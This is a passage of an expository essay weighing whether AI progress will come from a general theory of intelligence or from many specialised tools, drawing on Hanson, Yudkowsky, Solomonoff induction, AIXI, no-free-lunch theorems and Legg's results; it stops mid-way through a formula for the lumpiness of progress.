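# Whether to expect a general theory of intelligence or a breakthrough algorithm in AI

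## The question and the two views

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do mental work, such as recognising faces, translating, planning or proving theorems. People in the field disagree about where further progress will come from. Some expect that intelligence rests on a few general principles, and that finding them, or finding one great algorithm, will transform AI. Others think intelligence is mostly a large collection of separate skills and methods, and that machines get better as people improve these piece by piece. Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, is foremost among those who expect piecemeal progress. The question comes up most directly in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. One of the interviewers, Robert Long, asked Hanson why other people think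 there could be "general laws or general breakthroughs in intelligence", and what evidence would change his mind.

Long's phrase joins two different things. A general law of intelligence would be a short principle that explains or predicts intelligent performance across many kinds of task. A breakthrough algorithm would be a single new method that greatly raises performance across many tasks. People who hold the general-theory view think that a few powerful principles account for most of intelligence and that researchers can discover them. On the many-tools view, intelligence is mostly a collection of skills, modules or methods that each help with a limited range of tasks. Hanson calls these "not-fully-general tools".

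Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The result depends on millions or billions of adjustable values, which are set by training. During training, the network makes a prediction about an example, and a procedure measures the error and shifts every value slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over an enormous number of examples. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A system's architecture is its overall design, as distinct from the knowledge, data and detailed work that people put into it.

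### Why Hanson expects many small tools

Hanson counts as a tool anything that helps a person, a firm or a nation get something done, including what people learn at school or on the job. Hanson told AI Impacts that most tools in industry, academia and education are specific, and that the many small, specific ones are together worth more than the few general ones. Hanson describes the value of tools as following a power law, a distribution with many small items and a few very large ones. Power laws differ in whether the few largest items hold most of the total, and Hanson claims that for tools they do not.

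Suppose for simplicity that a system's total ability is the sum of equal contributions from its tools. If there are ten tools, doubling the contribution of one raises the total by 10%. If there are 100,000, it raises the total by only 0.001%. So when tools are small, innovations are small too, and even a big improvement to one of the bigger tools raises the total only a little. Hanson uses the word "lumpiness" for the degree to which total progress comes in a few large advances.

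Hanson thinks the record of computer science and of education fits this picture, since neither has produced many very large advances. He grants that there are some, but adds that a big idea usually needs many small complementary ones before it works, which smooths the pace further. So the reasonable default is to expect few very large advances in intelligence too, unless someone can explain why it should be different.

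Hanson supplies the reply an opponent would have to give, which is that researchers may have found only small lumps because they have not yet reached the "mother lode". If so, there are a few big things to find, past work has looked in the wrong places, and the pattern of past innovation is a poor guide to what will happen when someone looks in the right one. This can be true only if intelligence is fundamentally simple, made of something like ten big pieces rather than 100,000 small ones. The dispute over the size of future advances is therefore also a dispute over what intelligence is made of.

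Hanson suspects that academic habits lead people to think intelligence is simple. Scholars like to reduce a field to its essence, as physicists do with quantum mechanics, and they tend to picture intelligence as what the best scholars have. The mathematician John von Neumann was so much better than other people, and his results were so elegant, that people are tempted to credit him with five superior core abilities rather than 100,000 small advantages. Hanson thinks organisms, firms and nations are a better guide, because the data on how they compete are clearer and show that success comes from many small things. His explanation of the academics' view is a guess at their motives, though, and they could hold a true belief for poor reasons.

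A harder problem for the argument is that some tools make other tools. If one learning method can produce thousands of narrow skills, counting each tool separately does not properly measure its value. Hanson told AI Impacts that the phrase "machine learning" encourages the hope that one need only switch on a general learning algorithm and let it search for the right system, but he replied that the search may not find what matters. He compared the brain to a program with 100 central lines of code and another 100,000 that deal with very specific things that happen only sometimes. Those extra lines evolved over a long time, and there may be no easy learning algorithm that recovers them outside the environment that shaped them. For the same reason, Hanson did not think in 2019 that machines had matched even a cockroach. A program that reproduced a few core insect abilities would not impress him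 much, because an insect must also handle all the small, messy problems, such as parasites.

### The general-theory view

The best-known statement of the opposite attitude is *Artificial Addition* (2007), a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who used to share a blog with Hanson. It describes a world in which people can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their engineers build calculators by typing in sums one at a time. The machines store the sums of numbers up to one hundred and return an error for two hundred plus two hundred. Specialists build narrow "arithmeticians" for the numbers between twenty and thirty. Progress in the two hundreds is so slow that experts think general addition is at least a century away.

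A table of every sum of two numbers from zero to one hundred has 10,201 entries and cannot add larger numbers. The method children learn needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. Nobody in the story looks for that rule. Some propose that the machine learn by observing apples, read sums off the Web, or evolve. Others propose waiting until computers have the power of a brain, or training a neural network that can add without anyone understanding how. Yudkowsky concludes that these are all ways of working around a missing insight, and that people who lack the insight cannot tell that their schemes depend on it.

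The essay also gives a real example of one compact idea replacing many special cases. Suppose a burglar alarm goes off. There was probably a burglar, but if we then learn of a small earthquake nearby, there probably wasn't. Ordinary logic handles this badly because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, so researchers invented dozens of special logics to deal with the problem. Then the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the theory of Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which events influence which and assign probabilities to them. In a Bayesian network, learning of the earthquake automatically lowers the probability of a burglar.

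The parable shows what the search for intelligence would look like if intelligence had a short rule, as readers already know addition does. It gives no reason to think that intelligence has one. Two of the schemes Yudkowsky ridicules in it, training a network nobody understands and letting the machine learn from the Web, are close to how developers went on to build language models. He later conceded that AI has advanced in recent years by "growing" systems and not by deepening anyone's understanding of intelligence, while attempts to understand it ran into years of dead ends. This admission opens *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

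Yudkowsky and Soares still think there is something to understand. They compare intelligence to fire. Chemists know what fire is and why it happens, even though no two logs burn alike and nobody will ever predict which splinter becomes the first ember to float off. In the same way, a particular language model might stay baffling for decades while a science of intelligence in general succeeds. They also point out that some questions that once sounded hopelessly philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, now have exact mathematical answers. Michael Nielsen draws a similar lesson from astronomy in his textbook chapter *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence*, hosted by LibreTexts. In the 16th century only a foolish optimist would have expected a few principles to cover stars, planets and comets, but in the 17th Isaac Newton supplied them. These precedents are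 real, but they were selected, and it would be just as easy to list subjects in which nobody has found such principles.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave this outlook a name in 2018 in order to criticise it: "realism about rationality". Ngo contrasts momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an exact equation and prove things about it. Biologists cannot do without the idea of fitness, but none of them can write a simple equation for it, because an animal's fitness depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to resemble momentum. Ngo's list of the beliefs that then seem natural starts with a simple yet powerful theoretical framework for intelligence in general, and goes a good deal further:

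- There is an ideal theory of how to make decisions.
- Any given body of evidence fixes how strongly one ought to believe a claim, even for a thinker with limited computing power.
- The mathematics of idealised computers is the foundation of a theory of knowledge.
- A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann, by which ideally rational people who share their starting assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, matters for actual humans.
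- Human-level AI will very likely be an agent, a system that pursues goals.
- Some moral reasoning is simply correct, much as in mathematics.
- It makes sense to define what humanity would want after idealised reflection.
- Contradictory beliefs or preferences are really bad, even when they do no visible harm.

Someone could easily accept the general framework and reject half of the other items. Ngo did not say that every item was false. He was doubtful because intelligence has looked messy wherever people have observed it, in humans, animals and neural networks, though he acknowledged that the human ability to cope with unfamiliar domains is evidence for the other side. He has since written that he changed his mind dramatically and now holds a position very close to the one he had attacked.

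Believers in general principles also differ over how simple intelligence is. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described a complex "supersystem" of interdependent, specialised processes, arranged in five levels from code up to deliberation. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* takes the extreme position that general intelligence is all or nothing. It compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A machine either has that property or lacks it, and needs very little machinery to have it. If general intelligence works the same way, a system that acquires it becomes different in kind from everything just below it, though its visible abilities may take a while to catch up. The analogy makes such a threshold conceivable, but showing that minds have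 one requires separate evidence.

### Laws and breakthroughs can come apart

It is natural to expect a general theory of intelligence and a breakthrough in AI to come together. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the engineering project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) quotes the remark and builds a forecasting scheme on it. The paper argues that the more intelligence follows from simple general principles, the more we should expect human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, without much warning. If intelligence is instead a "swiss army knife" of special-case solutions, an image from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, then development should be gradual and rely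 on black boxes, systems whose workings nobody can follow.

McCarthy forecasts both a law and a breakthrough, with researchers finding the law and deriving the algorithm from it. Hanson expects neither. But there can also be a law with no breakthrough. The laws of thermodynamics are short and govern every steam engine, yet as Hanson recalls the data, the best locomotives since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. Engineers who knew the laws still had to work on boilers and valves. Salamon and colleagues point to a purer example in AI. Some learning algorithms fit in 100 lines of code and, given infinite computing power, would in the long run predict any data source at least as well as any other computable predictor. Their principle is short and general, but nobody can run them because they need infinite computing power.

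The remaining combination is a breakthrough algorithm without a general law. It does not fit the 2010 forecasting scheme, which pairs black boxes with gradual progress. Evolution produced the human brain without any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to their book, liken present-day AI to alchemy before chemistry, a craft that gets results its practitioners cannot explain. If one training method were responsible for most of those results, AI would have had its breakthrough algorithm while still lacking the general law. Researchers can measure whether any single method accounts for that much, which is a separate question from whether anybody understands why the method works.

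Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about a further question, "foom", the idea that a single AI project could improve so quickly that it outruns the rest of the world. Their exchanges appeared on the blog they shared and were later collected as a book. Lumpiness matters to foom because a team that finds one very large lump might leap far ahead of its rivals. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, lists what else has to happen. An AI that is trying to improve itself must find a far faster way of doing so, the new way must work across a very wide range of tasks and keep working over many orders of magnitude, and the system must turn from a tool into an agent whose goals change radically as it grows. Hanson put the probability of all this happening at much less than one percent. Someone could agree with that figure and still expect a general theory of intelligence, or a great algorithm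 that every laboratory adopts within months.

### What would change minds

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are subjective, philosophical disagreements about how technology changes rather than about the technologies themselves. This view has some merit, since Hanson reasons from the history of innovation and Yudkowsky from the history of scientific insight. But Hanson has said fairly precisely what would change his mind, after Yudkowsky complained in a podcast that it was hard to see what could, short of the world ending.

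Hanson told AI Impacts that the most obvious evidence would be big innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance. He does not think one is enough. When Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, cited a program that had taught itself the board game Go as evidence for his side, Hanson replied that a single large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. Hanson repeated in a March 2018 blog post that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. He did not say how big the lumps must be or how close together, so people could disagree about whether a later pair of events qualifies.

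Architecture offers a cleaner test. As a researcher, Hanson had noticed that AI papers often presented a box diagram of the system's architecture and credited it for the system's success, when good systems seemed to be good because someone had done a lot of detailed work to make them run. He writes in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser reproduces, that high-level architecture mattered only modestly for performance over 60 years of AI research. Researchers could check this by building systems with different architectures, separately varying the effort put into the details of each, and measuring how much of the difference in performance comes from architecture and how much from effort. If a better architecture improves performance by 10%, it deserves attention but will not change when powerful AI arrives. If it improves performance by a factor of 10 or 100, somebody could find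 one and suddenly be far ahead of everyone else, and Hanson would have to reconsider his view.

The 2018 post adds a test based on citations. The distribution of citations among papers looks remarkably similar in every field, and Hanson would take unusually unequal citations in recent machine learning as a sign that progress there is unusually lumpy. He soon noted that an opponent could argue that citations track only the rank of an advance within its field, in which case the distribution would look the same however large the top advances were. Hanson thought that unlikely, but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

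Hanson's last test is whether human brains differ greatly in architecture from those of other primates. A major difference, such as an extra structure that lets people do more with abstract ideas, would count against his view. As he understands the research, human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and modest improvements in watching, imitating and speaking took humans past the threshold at which culture could accumulate. He also warned that neuroscientists might find one simple algorithm that explains 90% of the brain's tissue and still understand very little of what the brain does. Most programs spend most of their running time in a few lines of code, and in a brain, where everything runs in parallel, the equivalent of those lines would fill most of the volume.

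The general-theory view must also be open to contrary evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares give an example. If neuroscientists had found a separate brain area for each thing people can do, even designing nuclear reactors, that would have been good reason to suspect that there are no deep principles of intelligence. In fact, people invented reactors using brains that evolved while their ancestors were chipping handaxes. Hanson's account of culture weakens this evidence, though. He holds that an individual human without culture is not much better than a chimpanzee. If so, inventing the reactor depended heavily on narrow tools accumulated over thousands of years.

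Learning provides a test that depends less on prehistory. If every kind of thinking relies mainly on the same few principles, then a student or a machine that gets better at one task should often get better at others, even ones that seem quite different. If learning persistently failed to carry over, that would support Hanson's view over his opponents'. Salamon and colleagues propose an evolutionary version of the test. If intelligence follows from general principles, evolution should be able to raise it by adding more copies of existing brain structures, much as engineers speed up a parallel computer by adding more of the same circuits. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks, no simple mutation should help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. They found that the evidence available in 2010 modestly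 favoured general principles, but called it extremely preliminary.

A positive result on any of these tests would still need careful interpretation, because a large enough set of narrow tools can pass for a general ability. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives an example, even though it argues firmly for the general-theory view. If a language model is told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 and is asked for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2. This looks like reasoning about something new, since the model has almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable. The essay attributes the answer to a huge tree of ready-made modules learned in training, from "solve an equation" up to "do mathematics", each with blanks that the prompt fills in. This is very nearly Hanson's toolbox. Such a toolbox and a general intelligence would both solve familiar kinds of problem,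 so problems for which no ready-made module could exist are a much better test.

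## What mathematics says about a universal method

A system that has no ready-made module for a problem can solve it only if it can learn from whatever data the problem supplies. Mathematicians have asked whether a single method could learn from every kind of data. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a method that in one exact sense can, but nobody can run it. Other theorems seem to show that no way of learning is better than any other. How far these results apply to real minds and machines depends on the assumptions behind each one.

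### Solomonoff induction

Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. But *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit the four numbers equally well. People prefer 10 because "add two" is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor.

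Solomonoff turned the razor into arithmetic. He treated every possible explanation of some data as a computer program that prints the data. The programs are strings of 0s and 1s, written for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program at all. Each program gets a weight, which halves with every extra bit of length. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives the formula, which in slightly fuller notation is:

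$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here x is the data so far, U is the machine, p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. The sum covers every program whose output begins with x. To predict the next symbol, one compares M for the data followed by a 0 with M for the data followed by a 1. If the shortest program for one continuation is 30 bits shorter than the shortest for the other, it has about a billion times the weight. A program drops out of the sum only when its output contradicts the data. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces this part of the method to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the facts.

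The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros in a row have a very low K because a short loop prints them, whereas a long string of coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) restates a theorem that if a deterministic program unknown to the predictor produces the data, the total number of wrong predictions Solomonoff's method will ever make is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's K. This holds for any data that such a program could have produced, whether they come from planets, grammar or the stock market.

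### AIXI and the measure of universal intelligence

An intelligent system must act as well as predict. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to an agent called AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action, and its environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits the history so far and gives more weight to simpler ones. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter's introduction to the theory, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, emphasises that AIXI has no adjustable parameters and assumes only that its environment is computable.

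Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define intelligence itself. They collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for this is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and produces the next action.
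- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.

The measure favours breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it did superbly in one fairly complex environment and could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner scores higher because nearly every environment has some regularity that it can exploit. AIXI has the highest score because its designer built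 it to maximise the same weighted sum.

No computer can calculate AIXI's choices. To be sure of finding the shortest program that prints a string, one would have to run all the shorter ones. Some of these never finish, and no procedure can always distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Even if K were computable, weighing every possible future would take far too much computation. AIXI can therefore only be approximated. Hutter reports that one approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, made a preliminary attempt to turn the formula into a practical test for programs. These results were modest, and the neural networks that have since gone much further were not derived from the AIXI formula.

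Hutter expects a model of human intelligence to be messy. He argues only that ideal rational behaviour has a short definition from which planning, learning and the rest follow. He compares this to the rule "square z and add c", which fits on one line but produces an endlessly intricate fractal when repeated.

### How much depends on the reference machine

Both formulas refer to program lengths, and a program may be short on one machine and long on another. For prediction this matters little in the long run. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it has a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to every K, and at most a fixed number of errors to Solomonoff's total. (If the translator is longer than all the data one will ever see, the guarantee is worthless in practice.)

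The choice of machine can be disastrous for an agent. Leike and Hutter prove this by taking an arbitrary policy, such as "always turn left", and building a universal machine that gives great weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. With one setting of their construction, AIXI starts out 99% certain that it is in this environment. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI keeps turning left as long as it expects more than that from doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because until it turns right, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world.

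Passive predictors can correct a bad starting assumption because the data arrive whatever they predict. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and AIXI does not explore enough to make that correction. So if one machine defines the agent and another defines the test, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter therefore call the Legg–Hutter measure entirely subjective.

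Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. As Hibbard (2014) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, this means that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter also show that this result doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies, because every policy, however unintelligent, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments.

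Their machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Adding some deliberate exploration to AIXI also helps. But nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural machine, so a universal method still needs a good starting bias from outside the formula.

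Hibbard argues that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, because a system that starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth will do better here, even though it would do worse in worlds without roads. Hanson counts this kind of built-in knowledge as tools.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s several mathematicians proved results that appear to rule out universal learning. Suppose, as a small example, that there are three inputs, each labeled 0 or 1. There are eight ways to label them, from 000 to 111. A learner sees the labels of the first two inputs and must guess the label of the third. One rule is to copy the second label, and another is to reverse it.

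| Labels seen | Functions that still fit | Copying is right for | Reversing is right for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Once the learner has seen the labels of two inputs, two of the eight possible functions remain, and they disagree about the third input. Any rule for guessing the third label is therefore right for four of the eight functions. Occam's razor, for example, would guess 0 after seeing 0 and 0, which is right for one of the two remaining functions. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, for any number of inputs, every learner's accuracy on unseen cases averages exactly 50% over all possible labellings. By a related theorem, every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly.

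The 50% figure is an average that counts all eight functions equally. If labellings are drawn uniformly, the labels already seen carry no information about the rest, so learning is impossible by construction. The theorems therefore don't show, as people often assume, that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed method, which would support the many-tools view. Legg and Hutter made this point in reply to a critic who had used the theorem against universal intelligence, since their formula does not weight all environments equally.

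Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real-world data aren't drawn uniformly at random. Random strings are almost never compressible: the chance that some program at least 21 bits shorter than a random string will print it is at most about one in a million. The researchers trained neural networks on a range of datasets and used each network to compress its dataset's labels, counting the bits needed to store the network itself. On most of the datasets, the labels took far less space than random labels would need.

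They then gave tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, to a type of network designed for pictures. Each column became one pixel of a meaningless image. The network's design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. It still predicted well, even though these pixels were not. Its accuracy was close to the level guaranteed by a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of its solution.

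Language models are also biased toward simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from short arithmetic expressions, for example 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, gave to each. The probability fell exponentially as the expressions got longer, much as in Solomonoff's formula, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random values, produced simple sequences far more often than chance would.

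Choosing between methods need not require a human expert. A program could test 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and pick the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that, with more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error rate on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. A single automatic procedure can therefore contain many specialised learners and select among them.

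This refutes the no free lunch argument against general methods, but gives much less support to the general-theory view. A program of 100,000 lines that reproduced a trillion bits of data would compress the data enormously, yet it could still consist of 100,000 separate facts. Hanson's picture of the mind is as far from a uniform random draw as Yudkowsky's. The experiments do show that one learner can pick up regularities in fields it was not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues also note that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out some short algorithms.

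### Legg's theorems about simple predictors

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a more serious difficulty for elegant theories. Solomonoff's method is elegant but incomputable, so Legg asked whether a program that can run could be both simple and nearly as powerful. His predictors read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit, with no limit on time, memory or data. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

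The argument begins by constructing a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong. At each step, the predictor is run and the next symbol is set to the opposite of its guess. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards repeats the last symbol it saw. The resulting sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a simple alternating pattern, yet this predictor is wrong about every symbol. The program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

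Now suppose a computable predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits. The trick produces a sequence it cannot learn, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor must have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also proves that predictors of roughly this size exist, so the bound is nearly exact.

Above a certain complexity, powerful predictors exist, but nobody can prove that any particular one is powerful. Suppose such proofs did exist. A program could then search through all possible mathematical proofs until it found one showing that some particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, and print that predictor. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. It would therefore be a short description of a predictor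 that, by the previous theorem, has no short description, which is a contradiction. Legg puts the threshold at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of machine and axioms, which is only about 125 characters of program. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment.

A simple learner can still get its complexity from data. The theorem counts only what is in the predictor before it sees any data, and it requires success on every sequence up to a given complexity. In the same paper, Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence that is not extraordinarily slow to compute, however complex the sequence. After seeing n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, keeps those whose output matches the data, and predicts from the first on the list. It eventually settles on a correct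 program for any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are therefore too slow to compute in practice.

So a short learning program can acquire a great deal of detailed knowledge from data. Modern machine learning works somewhat like this. Goldblum and colleagues mention that the code for a nearly state-of-the-art vision network fits in 280 characters, though it relies on a large software library, while the network has millions of trained values.

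Legg's predictor is short, but after 100 symbols it may need around 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for its next guess, far more than any conceivable computer could perform. Legg observes that the problem becomes trivial if one limits the time for producing the sequence but not for predicting it, and much harder to analyse if one limits both. Neither of Legg's results shows whether a feasible search would find the thousands of particulars that matter, which Hanson doubted.

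### Marr's two kinds of theory

Some thirty years earlier, the neuroscientist David Marr had asked what a theory of intelligence could look like. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separates what a system computes, and why, from how it does so. For example, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies, has a clear mathematical theory. That theory stays the same whether engineers calculate the transform with various algorithms or with lenses and light. Marr says that a problem like this has a Type 1 theory, which only has to be found once.

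Other problems may have only what Marr calls a Type 2 theory. In these problems, many processes act at once, and their interaction "is its own simplest description". His example is how a protein folds. Many forces act on the chain as it moves, but only a few matter at any given moment, and those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, but most forces turn out to be crucial at some stage. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the solution to a Type 2 problem can't be compressed.

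Marr thought that some parts of intelligence would be of this second kind. To separate an object from its background, the visual system may use many unrelated facts about how matter holds together, which researchers would have to work out one by one. English grammar might also be a set of conventions for putting thoughts into a sequence of words, with no deep principle behind it. He saw no reason why one theory should explain every part of vision, since evolution added new modules as they became useful. But he only partly agreed with Hanson. He reported that many in the field expected to find at least one important principle underlying intelligence, and he thought he could already see the outlines of a few.

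A large, clumsy program that works may obscure the one idea that would have made it unnecessary, as in Yudkowsky's parable of the engineers who typed in sums. A simple theory may also fit most of the data and still be false. The psychologist Béla Julesz proposed a concise statistical rule for when people can tell two textures apart, then found textures that broke it. Failing to find a Type 1 theory doesn't prove that there isn't one. Marr adds in a note that the two types are the ends of a spectrum.

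AIXI does poorly by his standard for a good theory. He noted that exhaustive search could in principle solve chess by examining every possible game, but he did not think this told anyone much about chess. To him, the interesting work was finding the pieces of computation that players actually use. AIXI applies exhaustive search to everything. It specifies exactly what an ideal agent would compute, but not how anything could compute it in a reasonable time, which is what AI research is mostly about.

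AlphaFold, a neural network system that DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the shapes of proteins with great accuracy. It succeeded because it was trained on known structures and had a design adapted to the task, but it did not give biologists a short theory of protein folding. Machine learning can therefore succeed on a problem that stays at the messy end of Marr's spectrum.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

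These abstract questions became a public dispute in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (The Decoder) reports that he considers human intelligence highly specialised and its apparent generality an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible lines of play in memory. *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (Fast Company, 2025) also quotes him arguing that people are general over all the problems they can imagine, but that there are many they can't imagine. He said there are "lots of mathematical arguments" for this.

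Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it meets. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so their architecture could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also noted that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, and found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

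LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people define generality by what humans can do and then admire humans for having it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, who is good at chess only by human standards. They doubt that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, but argue that even if it is, its finite time and memory limit it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also argue that a system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each, and that with infinitely many tasks the share falls to zero.

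The point about finite resources is a good answer to Hassabis. Legg's short predictor could also learn anything given unlimited time, but it would be useless in practice. The "tiny sliver" argument, however, repeats the mistake of counting all functions equally. Just ten yes-or-no inputs allow 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, a number with more than 300 digits, and nearly all of them are random tables with no pattern to find. A mind's inability to learn them is not a defect. Legg and Hutter themselves suggested in 2007 that humans might not score especially well on their measure of universal intelligence, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

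The argument about energy assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. If tasks have a common structure, learning one reduces the effort needed to learn the next, and a broad system may do better than a narrow one. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several related tasks at once can help, but note that it can also do harm when the tasks compete for the network's capacity. No theorem settles which effect is larger for the tasks people care about, so it has to be measured.

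They are also more open to general methods than the quarrel suggests. They would judge AI by how fast it learns new skills, and they recommend self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, because it supplies generic knowledge that many specialist systems can use. They also accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which use growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They think different AI systems should fold proteins and fold laundry, but they leave room for both systems to learn in much the same way. A method that could produce specialist systems for almost anything would count as a breakthrough algorithm even if none of them had a general mind.

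## How unevenly past progress has been spread across inventions, papers and algorithms

Hanson argues from the record of past progress because no theorem determines how large the next advance in AI will be. That record covers scientific papers, patents, machines and algorithms, and estimates based on it are quite different depending on what one counts.

### A formula for lumpiness

Hanson claims that the few largest tools do not hold most of the total value. Whether he is right depends on the tail index, which measures how quickly items become rarer as their size increases. In the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, the fraction of items larger than x is (m/x)ᵃ, where m is the size of the smallest item and a is the tail index. Items ten times as large are ten times as rare when a is 1 and a hundred times as rare when a is 2, so the largest items hold a smaller share of the total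 when a is higher.

Suppose we want the share of the total that belongs to the top fraction q of items. Setting (m/x)ᵃ equal to q gives a cut-off size of m·q^(−1/a). As long as a is greater than 1, the average size of the items above any cut-off is a/(a − 1) times the cut-off. So the average item in the top fraction is q^(−1/a) times as large as the average item overall. Multiplying by q, the fraction of items involved, gives their share:

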